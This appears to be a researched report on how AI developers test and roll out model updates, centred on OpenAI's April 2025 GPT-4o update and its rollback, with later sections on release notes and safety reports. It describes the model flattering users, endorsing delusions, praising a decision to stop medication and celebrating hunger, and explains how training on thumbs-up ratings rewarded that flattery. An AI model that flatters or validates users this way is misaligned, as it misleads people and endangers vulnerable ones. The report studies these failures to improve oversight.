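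The calculation counts users rather than answers because one annoyed user may give ten thumbs-downs in an evening, and those are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that treating repeated observations from the same user as independent inflated the rate of false alarms, so they corrected for this.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose the update upsets one user in a thousand, and the share of them who give a thumbs-down rises from 5% to 25%. The overall rate rises by only 0.02 points, and the test with 5 million users in each group would miss it about 70% of the time. But the new version's group contains about 5,000 of these users, and a developer who knew which users to look at could detect the difference by comparing a few dozen of them with similar users in the control group.

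### Rare harms

A harm that occurs on average once in a million conversations has about a 37% chance of not occurring in a million conversations, and about a 5% chance of not occurring in three million.

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every million conversations. If 5 million users receive the update and each has ten conversations a week, there will be about 50 cases a week, but someone still has to find them among 50 million conversations. An automatic filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would produce about 50,000 false leads, even if it caught every real case. Thumbs-down ratings may not help either, since a person who gets a dangerous answer may be pleased with it.

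The developer also has to show that the update caused the harm. If the old model produced 25 such cases in the same number of conversations, 50 from the new model is fairly strong evidence of a problem, but 35 could easily be chance. A live test is therefore of limited use for very rare harms unless the developer already knows what they look like.

Tests can miss even common faults if no metric records them. During internal testing, Copilot's developers noticed that the model sometimes wrote correct code but inserted it a line or more away from where it belonged. Neither their automated benchmarks nor their A/B tests had detected this. The developers turned such failures into a short list of cases that later versions had to pass before going to users.

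### Slow effects and answers that please at once

A new tone or layout can attract extra use simply because it is new. LinkedIn found that the effects of drastic changes to its interface often faded, which is one reason for the full week at 50%. Conversely, an improvement may look like no change at first. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, points out that people who have learnt not to ask the old model for something will not immediately discover that the new one can do it.

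Li also shows how a better model can lose an A/B test. In her example, 100 people ask each of two models for a routine email, and both models write a usable one 90% of the time. Most of the new model's drafts are excellent, while most of the old model's are bland, so the new model's users trust it with something harder, such as a message raising a concern with a team. The new model succeeds on 70% of these difficult emails and the old one on only 30%. In the second round, 80 of the new model's 90 remaining users ask for a difficult email, against 10 of the old model's. The new model's success rate falls to 72.2%, compared with 83.3% for the old one, although the new model is at least as good at both tasks.

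A developer can avoid this reversal by giving both models the same prompts, as OpenAI does when it replays old conversations before a launch. But this method leaves out the change in what people ask for, which may be the main benefit of the better model. Li suggests reporting which tasks people brought to each model and how well the model did on each task.

Some effects take longer to appear than any of these tests last. It may take months to see whether a chatbot makes someone dependent on it, or worse at writing without it. LinkedIn sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether an effect lasts. Doing this with a language model means running the old weights until the comparison ends, and the next update may arrive before then. DeepSeek, for example, replaced V3.1-Terminus after seven days.

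Small changes can also add up across updates. If ten updates in a row each raised the thumbs-down rate by 0.01 points, the test with 5 million users in each group would usually miss every one. The same test would easily detect the combined increase of 0.1 points if one group still had the original version, but developers seldom have that comparison. Microsoft's developers tested the Copilot model in two stages, but they compared each stage with the system then in use and declined to combine the results into a total effect.

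The hardest problem is that most of these metrics measure what people like now. OpenAI learnt this in April 2025, when users in an A/B test liked a GPT-4o update that the company soon withdrew because it flattered people. Meta judges its characters by engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people use them. One version increased how much people used them by 19.4%, but the figure doesn't show whether the characters were better company or some users had formed a habit they would rather not have. Meta decides on safety separately. Nie and colleagues report that a model must pass automated checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) before it goes into the product.

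LinkedIn's definition of risk counts the size of a change in a metric, whether it rises or falls, because the company has seen apparent improvements that turned out to be bad. Such a rule would help here by stopping the rollout after a sudden jump in thumbs-up ratings until someone had read the conversations and found the cause.

### How much harm a small first group prevents

A developer can compare ways of releasing an update by multiplying the share of users who have a fault by the number of days they have it. If everyone gets a faulty update and the developer withdraws it after three days, the result is 3. If 1% of users get it for the same three days, the result is 0.03. Google makes the same kind of calculation for software errors. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and gets 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

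Google notes that this arithmetic assumes the developer finds the fault equally fast in either case. Fewer users produce fewer complaints and less data, so finding the fault may take longer. The table shows some possible schedules, including an example from Uber in which the share grows from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on successive days.

| Release | When the developer finds the fault | Full-user-base days |
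|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | After 3 days | 3.00 |
| 1% of users | After 3 days | 0.03 |
| 1% of users | After 30 days | 0.30 |
| Uber's schedule | At the end of day 3 | 0.26 |
| Uber's schedule | At the end of day 5 | 1.76 |
| 1% for a week, then everyone | 3 days after the full release | 3.07 |

Even if detection takes ten times as long, testing on 1% of users prevents 90% of the harm. The advantage disappears only if detection takes 100 times as long, which can happen when the developer recognises a fault only after a fixed number of reports. If all users together would produce that many reports in three days, a 1% group would need 300 days. No company would wait that long, so it would release the update to everyone after a week with few reports, and the test would have prevented no harm.

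A fault can go uncorrected for weeks even when an update isn't limited to a small group of users. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear to freeze. It reversed the change 34 days later, after users said they preferred the more intelligent setting. If only 1% of users had received the new default, Anthropic would have heard from far fewer of them, and comparing them with a control group would have mattered more.

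A slow rollout can also do more harm than a faster one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses as much revenue as giving it to all users for 1.4 days, and the test still cannot detect the loss. Testing it on 50% of users for two days loses the equivalent of one day and can detect it. This reasoning works well for revenue, where the company can add up small losses. It is harder to accept for a fault that might seriously hurt someone, because moving quickly to 50% exposes many more people before anyone knows what the fault is.

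### Experimenting without telling users

A developer posting as ramoz complained that Anthropic was silently testing versions of Claude Code's plan mode, in which the tool proposes steps before changing any code, on paying customers. Ramoz accepted A/B testing in principle but wanted a way to opt out, and objected to Anthropic treating a professional tool like a consumer app. The complaint has merit because someone who relies on a tool for work may lose hours looking for a mistake in their own code or instructions when the cause is the version they were assigned. A company evaluating the tool for its staff has a similar problem, since its results may come from a version that few other customers have.

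The main argument for testing updates without asking users is that the company would otherwise change the product for everyone. A test exposes fewer people to a bad update and gives the company a better chance of noticing that it is bad. Asking permission each time would also be impractical for a company that runs thousands of experiments a year, most of them trivial. These are good reasons to test an update that the company expects to be an improvement, but they do not cover an experiment that makes the service worse on purpose. LinkedIn, for instance, has deliberately slowed down its pages to learn how speed affects use. A developer could similarly cut a model's reasoning budget to see how much quality users will give up before they complain. Those users would get a worse service so that the company can learn something, and any who pay for it would get less than they paid for.

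University researchers usually need consent, or an ethics board's permission to do without it, before they experiment on people. A company that adopted this standard could tell people that they are in a study without telling them what it measures, which would address the objection that people behave differently when they know about a test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research firm, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. During the session they saw a request to approve a dangerous command, and human review caught only 13.6% of these requests. So the notice did not make them vigilant, although they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than on their own projects. In a live test, the company could show the same notice to both groups, so any effect of the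 notice would largely cancel out.

A developer can also test an update on volunteers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Volunteers have consented to the test, but Xia and colleagues warn that people who sign up for early versions tend to be enthusiasts and are not typical of users in general. A developer can still compare versions fairly among volunteers by randomly assigning them to the old or new one, but the results are less certain to apply to other users.

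A company could also avoid experimenting on people by having language models play the users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) conclude in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that the result is correct only by assumption, and that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would help most.

Consent also gives little protection to someone in distress who clicks past a notice. Checking the update before the test protects such users better. In the chatbot trials that *SAGE* describes, a new prompt must pass clinical review before any user gets it.

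Companies could at least announce tests in advance. When Anthropic tried removing Claude Code from its Pro plan for about 2% of new subscribers, people noticed that one page no longer listed the tool while others still did. The company's head of growth confirmed the experiment only afterwards, according to Itdaily's *Anthropic tests removing Claude Code from Pro subscription*. This was a test of a subscription offer, not of a model, but a one-sentence notice on the same page could have prevented the confusion.

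A large service could offer the opt-out ramoz wanted and still have enough users for its tests. If a tenth of users opted out, the 1% group in the earlier example would shrink from 5 million to 4.5 million, still six times the number needed to detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%. Those who opted out would probably include many professionals with established ways of working, so the test would be less informative about them. The company could partly make up for this by asking them directly before changing the version they use.

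## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, from approval to rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, to all ChatGPT users. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A critical commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called that explanation "paper thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a much fuller account, which covers the update from training to rollback. A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and differs from the company's account in a few places.

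### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025. Each update involved new post-training. Engineers often tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them in a single model and evaluated that model for launch.

The post-training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains the model on good answers from people or from existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals. They cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A simple way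 to write such a score is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is one reward signal and each w is its weight.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. These ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

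Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user ratings. Training on the primary signal alone favours the candid answer. If the primary signal is weighted at 60% and user ratings at 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so the model learns to flatter even though the primary signal still favours the candid answer.

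Besides using the ratings, OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of memory (information that ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations) and to learn from fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it alone. Suppose candid answers start 0.2 ahead of flattering ones, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.08. Any one change would leave candid answers 0.12 ahead, but all three together would put flattering answers 0.04 ahead. Testing the changes separately would not reveal this reversal, so testing the combined model matters most.

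How much each change contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated found that the main cause was giving too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Neither of OpenAI's reports mentions retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have been the direct way to measure each change's effect.

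### What each check found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The version that did best in those tests was called HH internally.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on stored prompts without involving users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good, including on the tests of behaviour. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model and the model's tendency to mirror them, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy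 in 2022.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used these tests more to track progress than to block a release. It red-teamed potentially frontier models and risky new products, and checked only the former for catastrophic risks, so a personality update to a year-old model probably needed neither. Tests designed around attackers are also unlikely to include a person asking for an opinion on a bad plan.

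OpenAI then ran what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge how it behaves. Accounts of what staff noticed differ. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the New York Times that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

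Both accounts could be accurate. Staff may have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a test finding, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Still, OpenAI's report gives the impression of vague unease, while the employees describe people who knew what was wrong.

A small number of users tried HH in the A/B test. Four employees told the New York Times that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for ChatGPT's managers. OpenAI has given no figures for the size of the test, its length or the strength of the preference.

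### Why the positive numbers won

The model had good scores, but a few expert testers disliked it, so OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI said it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded favourably. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

The choice was easier to defend beforehand than it seems now. Staff who know the old model well will often find a new tone strange, and a company that stopped for every such impression would release very little. After the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, acknowledged that some users had found the new personality creative and even inspiring for work such as brainstorming (VentureBeat, 2025).

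But these results supported the launch less than they seemed to. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the A/B test. A model trained to earn approval should do well on such a test even if its answers haven't improved in any other way. The offline tests measured other qualities, so their scores didn't address the testers' objection. Only the testers had evidence about the quality that turned out to matter, and OpenAI had no procedure for blocking a launch over doubts about a model's personality.

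OpenAI could also have delayed the launch to test HH for sycophancy, which is fairly easy to test for once someone suspects it. The testers could have written a few dozen bad plans and false beliefs, presented them to HH and the previous version, and counted how often each model agreed. That might have taken a few days. Work on sycophancy evaluations was already under way, but OpenAI did not wait for it.

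### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout; Sam Altman, its chief executive, announces the update on X |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | OpenAI monitors early use while users post examples of flattery |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
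| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback reaches free users first and paying users later; OpenAI publishes its first report |

Changing the system prompt was the fastest remedy, but it could not remove the cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who argued that fine-tuning a model to be sycophantic puts the behaviour into its weights, so a prompt cannot simply switch it off. Jang likewise considered system prompts too blunt to teach a model to disagree gracefully.

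The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Secondary accounts therefore differ on how long the update was live. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gives about three and a half days, and CNN (2025) gives four, measured from launch to the announcement of the rollback. A user in the first group to receive HH and the last to lose it would have had it for about five days.

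Some replies from those days were merely absurd. VentureBeat describes a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Other replies could have hurt someone. ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) cites a screenshot, reported by BBC News, in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was proud of a user for deciding to come off their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote sayings that celebrated hunger.

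These cases show what the model could do but not how often it did it, because people share the most striking replies and at least two of these users were deliberately testing the model. However, the model could not reliably detect that they were pretending, so a person who was really ill might have received much the same answer. OpenAI treated the examples as part of a wider problem, writing that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

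### What OpenAI told users and developers

Altman announced on 25 April that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". That day, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not yet published a change log. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April lists improvements in saving memories and solving scientific and technical problems. It also mentions "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

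Users could not have learnt from this that the model would be more flattering. But Altman admitted on X that GPT-4o still "glazes too much" (slang for excessive praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later conceded that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information.

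The update was therefore only partly silent. The public had a date and a short description from 25 April, although some users had received the new version the day before. The model was called "GPT-4o" before the update, during it and after the rollback, and the new version's label, HH, became public only with the New York Times investigation in November. Anyone who saved a conversation from that week has to work out which version produced the responses from the date and the order in which OpenAI moved its users.

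It is less clear whether the update reached developers through the API. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced an alias, "chatgpt-4o-latest", that would point to the latest GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so it should have moved to HH. The Decoder reported that the alias still followed the newest ChatGPT model, but Neowin reported on launch day that the update was only in ChatGPT and not yet available to developers.

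OpenAI's records do not settle whether the April update reached the API alias. According to the release note for the previous update, on 27 March, that version was available in the API under the alias. The April note does not mention the API. The API's separate changelog has no entry for the alias in April, but it also lacks one for the March change, so the missing April entry does not show that the alias stayed the same. The alias probably stayed on the March version, at least at first. Developers who had chosen a dated snapshot should have kept the same weights either way.

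### The version that came back

OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, the update from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* instead names the API snapshot of 20 November 2024. This is probably wrong, because OpenAI wrote that it had returned to the previous version, and its release notes list two more GPT-4o updates in ChatGPT between November and April.

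The difference matters because GG had a similar fault. As complaints about HH mounted, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). GG was one of those updates, but OpenAI kept it to preserve the March gains in mathematics, science and coding.

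OpenAI had received warnings about the model's behaviour before HH existed. In March, Altman and other executives got puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital, and three died. These cases span the spring and summer of 2025, so they don't show how much harm HH did in the few days it was live, and they cannot prove that the chatbot caused each crisis. But they give reason to doubt that the rollback returned people to a safe model.

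### Measuring the flattery afterwards

Outsiders soon built tests for sycophancy. On 30 April, Thacker (2025), in *Introducing the Glazing Score*, presented a benchmark that he and a friend had made in response to the update. Another, *Syco-bench*, which VentureBeat credits to the developer Tim Duffy, has four parts. They measure how often a model sides with the user against a friend, how far its opinion shifts towards the user's, whether it rates an idea more highly when the user claims it, and whether it plays along with delusions. The benchmark also compares each model with and without the system prompt from the provider's chat product, which helps to separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, ran tests of his own to find out what OpenAI would have seen if it had looked, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. He introduced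 them in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*

These tests came too late to reveal much about HH itself, because nobody outside OpenAI could query it once the rollback was complete. If the API alias never pointed to HH, outsiders could not have run a large automated test through the API even while the update was live. Tests in May could measure how sycophantic the restored model was, but not how much worse HH had been.

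OpenAI gave no score for HH in either report. The comparison with GPT-5 that it published in August used the latest GPT-4o, not the withdrawn version. After the rollback, CNN asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. One sensible answer is weak evidence that the rollback fixed the fault, particularly without HH's answer to the same question. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the difference between HH and GG, so estimates of the fault's size still rely on screenshots and OpenAI's own description.

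### Whether the process worked

OpenAI recovered quickly. It recognised the problem two days after completing the rollout, reduced it with a new prompt that night, and had everyone back on the old version, which it had kept ready to serve, two days later. Within the week it published an account of its mistakes, with dates. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse its change to Claude Code's default reasoning effort. OpenAI also argued that tests will never catch every subtle change in tone or style, and that real use helps to find the rest. If that is right, the sensible goal is to correct such faults quickly.

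OpenAI's own testers had noticed the problem before launch, so the company did not need 500 million weekly users to find it. OpenAI then expanded the rollout of HH from the first users to all of them in about a day, which left little time to learn from the first group. Keeping HH to a small group until the rollback would have spared nearly everyone else.

A slower rollout with the same measurements might have ended the same way. The A/B test had already tried HH on a small group, with encouraging results. OpenAI changed its mind because large numbers of people posted written descriptions of the replies. A small first group could have produced some of those complaints, but the company would have had to read them and give them more weight than the ratings.

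The speed of the correction also depended on how blatant the fault was. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, said that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and that later models would flatter more skilfully. GG gives his worry some support. It was milder than HH and had been the default for four weeks without a rollback, although Altman came to consider it too sycophantic as well. The April process could remove a bad update once the public had identified it, but could not reliably recognise one before launch, or after launch if the fault was less obvious.

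### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first report, OpenAI promised to adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, strengthen safeguards for honesty, and let more users test models before launch. It also planned to offer a choice of default personalities and look for ways to include broader public feedback. A choice of personality would help people who dislike an effusive tone, but it would do less for people who want agreement when they should not get it.

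The promises of 2 May were closer to the actual failures.

| Weakness in April | OpenAI's promise |
|---|---|
| Doubts about personality could not formally stop a launch | Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results are good |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations, and test more broadly whether models follow the Model Spec |
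| Expert testers had too little influence | Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision |
| The A/B test and offline evaluations missed the fault | Improve both |
| OpenAI had little detailed feedback from users before launch | Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates |
| OpenAI did not announce the update proactively, and its notes were vague | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

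Only the first promise, to block launches on qualitative evidence alone, would have applied directly to the decision in April. OpenAI did not set a threshold, say who would decide, or give outsiders a way to check the decision. The same managers could hear the same objection and again find it too weak. A sycophancy score would make that harder, because they would have to dismiss a test result as well as a colleague's objection.

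All of these tests take place before the full launch. OpenAI did not promise to measure sycophancy continuously in live conversations, although it did monitor content flags after deployment. On 6 June 2025, it rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deployment because automated tools had detected an increase in these flags. But a sycophantic reply, such as warm approval of a bad business plan, may not trigger any content flag.

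## Version names, release notes and safety reports for updates

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. To document an update properly, a provider has to publish the new version's name, the date it takes effect, the products affected, changes in behaviour, known regressions (what the new version does worse) and new safety results.

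Someone who saved a conversation can use the version name and release date to work out which version wrote it. The list of affected products matters because a provider may change its API but not its app, as DeepSeek did in July 2026. Developers can use the list of regressions to decide what to retest. New safety results are needed because the old ones describe a model that users no longer get.

Most updates come with less documentation. OpenAI's release note for a GPT-5.3 Instant update of 16 March 2026 is a single sentence, which mentions a better tone in follow-ups and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A full safety report would be excessive if only the wording changed, but readers have to trust OpenAI that nothing else did, and OpenAI had also expected the April 2025 update to be subtle. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode is more useful. OpenAI warned in it of odd changes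 in pitch and, rarely, sounds resembling adverts or background music, so users who heard these could find out that they were a known fault.

For some larger updates, OpenAI has published a safety report as well as a release note.

| Update | Who got it | What OpenAI wanted to improve | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | Users of ChatGPT's default model | Replies to people in distress | 24 days later |
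| GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro subscribers, in ordinary chat only | Accuracy and focus of everyday answers | Same day |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | Free and Go users, and people not signed in | Length and flattering tone of answers | Same day |

### GPT-5 Instant: scores after 24 days

OpenAI's release note of 3 October 2025 described the new training and a change to the router. ChatGPT had been sending sensitive parts of conversations to a slower reasoning model, and would now send them to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI considered just as good at handling them. The note included no test results.

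OpenAI published those on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the new version with one from 15 August. An automatic grader checked whether answers broke OpenAI's policies. The table shows some of the results.

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health: acceptable answers | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance: acceptable answers | 50.7% | 97.6% |
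| Self-harm intent: acceptable answers | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism: acceptable answers | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated answers | 49% | 52% |

The two largest gains are on tests that did not exist when the August version launched. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI later ran both tests on the August version, which it could do only because it still had it.

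OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Some of those failures will have been due to chance, so the old model looks worse on such a test than it would on a fresh set of cases. This effect seems unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 93%, but the exact size of the gain means little. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that these conversations are too rare for the company to rely only on measurements of real use.

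OpenAI also reported some slightly worse results without comment. On SimpleQA, correct answers fell by two points and hallucinated answers rose by three. The test has about 4,000 short factual questions, so the fall could be due to chance, but the rise probably isn't.

This delay probably harmed few people, since the update was mostly an improvement. A similar delay would matter much more after a bad update. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days, so a report on day 24 would have described a model that was no longer available.

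GPT-5's API snapshot is dated 7 August, but the comparison starts from 15 August. OpenAI's model release notes have no entry for 15 August, so they don't show what, if anything, changed between the two dates. A reader therefore cannot safely link the scores in the addendum to those in the original system card.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: two versions under one name

OpenAI documented the update of 6 August 2026 much more fully. The announcement said the model would give more direct answers with less formatting, and would correct the user when simply agreeing was no help. In internal tests with financial, medical and legal prompts, answers containing at least one factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The announcement also specified which products the update affected.

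The update did not get its own name. The July version stayed in Codex and ChatGPT Work under the same name, so someone who used Sol in an ordinary chat and then in Codex was using two different models. A score published for "GPT-5.6 Sol" after 6 August could be from either version.

The system card offers limited help in comparing the two versions of Sol. OpenAI compared the August version mainly with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ordinary chat. That is the right comparison for chat users who want to know whether the service got safer. One table includes both versions of Sol. On prompts about severe biological risks, the July version gave acceptable answers 94.3% of the time and the August version 95.4%. On prompts with both harmful and legitimate uses, the figures were 91.1% and 94.5%.

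OpenAI also disclosed a regression that it could not explain. In a test where a program plays a difficult user over a long conversation, the new Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm. OpenAI had seen no increase in bad replies on that subject in live experiments, so it released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results may be correct, because the simulated users are deliberately hard to handle and few real users behave like them. But live experiments easily miss rare harms, so the live result is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI did well to publish both results.

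OpenAI ran its hacking tests on near-final checkpoints, copies of the models saved shortly before training ended, rather than on the released version. It stated that it had added no training meant to improve hacking skills after saving them. It skipped its tests of whether the model could speed up AI research because August's Sol had similar capabilities to July's. It also left out one of three biology tests because the other two had already settled the outcome under its majority rule.

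These shortcuts are reasonable, because a provider that had to run the full set of tests for every small update would either update less often or test less carefully. But they mean that the system card for August's Sol relies partly on tests of July's model and partly on tests of a model that never reached users, and only OpenAI can judge whether the models were similar enough.

Safety reports can change too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. It recorded the correction in a change log at the top of the system card. Anyone quoting a score therefore needs the report's date as well as the model version.

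### GPT-6 Luna: a regression published on the day

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna with a new version on 29 October 2026, after it had been in ChatGPT for about three weeks. According to Infobae (2026), the addendum to the system card came out the same day and showed that the new version did worse on health questions and made more factual errors. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only after they had used up their GPT-6 messages.

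The table adds the August model that GPT-6 Luna had replaced. Its figures come from OpenAI's August system card.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in characters | 1,567 | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

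The two October columns are directly comparable. Comparisons with the August column are less certain, because OpenAI changes its graders and datasets over time and has warned against comparing scores across system cards. If the comparison holds, the health answers given to free users got worse twice in three months on the main test, although they improved on the questions meant for clinicians. OpenAI may have wanted a change because GPT-6 Luna's answers were more than twice as long as its predecessor's, but the update reversed only about a fifth of that increase.

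The 29 October version scored 2.2 points lower than the 7 October version on HealthBench, even after OpenAI's correction for length. Shorter answers have fewer chances to earn marks, which could in principle cause such a drop. In August, OpenAI deducted 2.99 points from the main score for every 500 characters above 2,000. By that rule, the 7 October version lost about 8.1 points and the 29 October version about 5.8. The correction therefore favored the shorter version by about 2.3 points, and without it the gap would have been about 4.5 points.

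Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop on MentalHealthBench, which covers mental health situations. The score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, and Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the drop is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

The new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six measures, though lower ones than August's GPT-5.6 Luna. These may be the measures from the August system card, where OpenAI used three sets of prompts and counted both the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. Shorter answers usually contain fewer claims, so fewer of them should contain a mistake. If more did, the individual claims must have become noticeably less reliable. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so readers cannot easily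 tell how large the increase was.

### Why a provider ships a version that scores worse

OpenAI traded a lower HealthBench score for shorter and less flattering answers, which HealthBench doesn't measure. A model that disagrees may serve someone with a bad plan better, even if it scores two points lower on health questions. A rule against any decline on any test would block almost every update and encourage providers to run fewer tests.

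But the October documents reported the update's drawbacks without showing its benefit. According to Infobae, which cites the AI news site Mixed, OpenAI's note on the update had no example conversations and no before-and-after results for flattery. OpenAI had promised sycophancy evaluations after April 2025, and the note was an obvious place to publish one. Without one, nobody outside the company can judge whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

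The choice of baseline also matters. OpenAI could point out that the new version still made fewer factual errors than the model free users had in August. That comparison is relevant to whether the service had become unacceptable, but it doesn't help someone who started using ChatGPT for medical questions on 10 October and got a less accurate model on the 29th.

Cost may have been a factor, since shorter answers take less computing and free users had had unlimited text chats since August, but there is no public evidence that it was the deciding one. Still, the people who received the weaker version mostly paid little or nothing and had the least choice of model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* noted in August, when OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, that smaller models generally make more mistakes.

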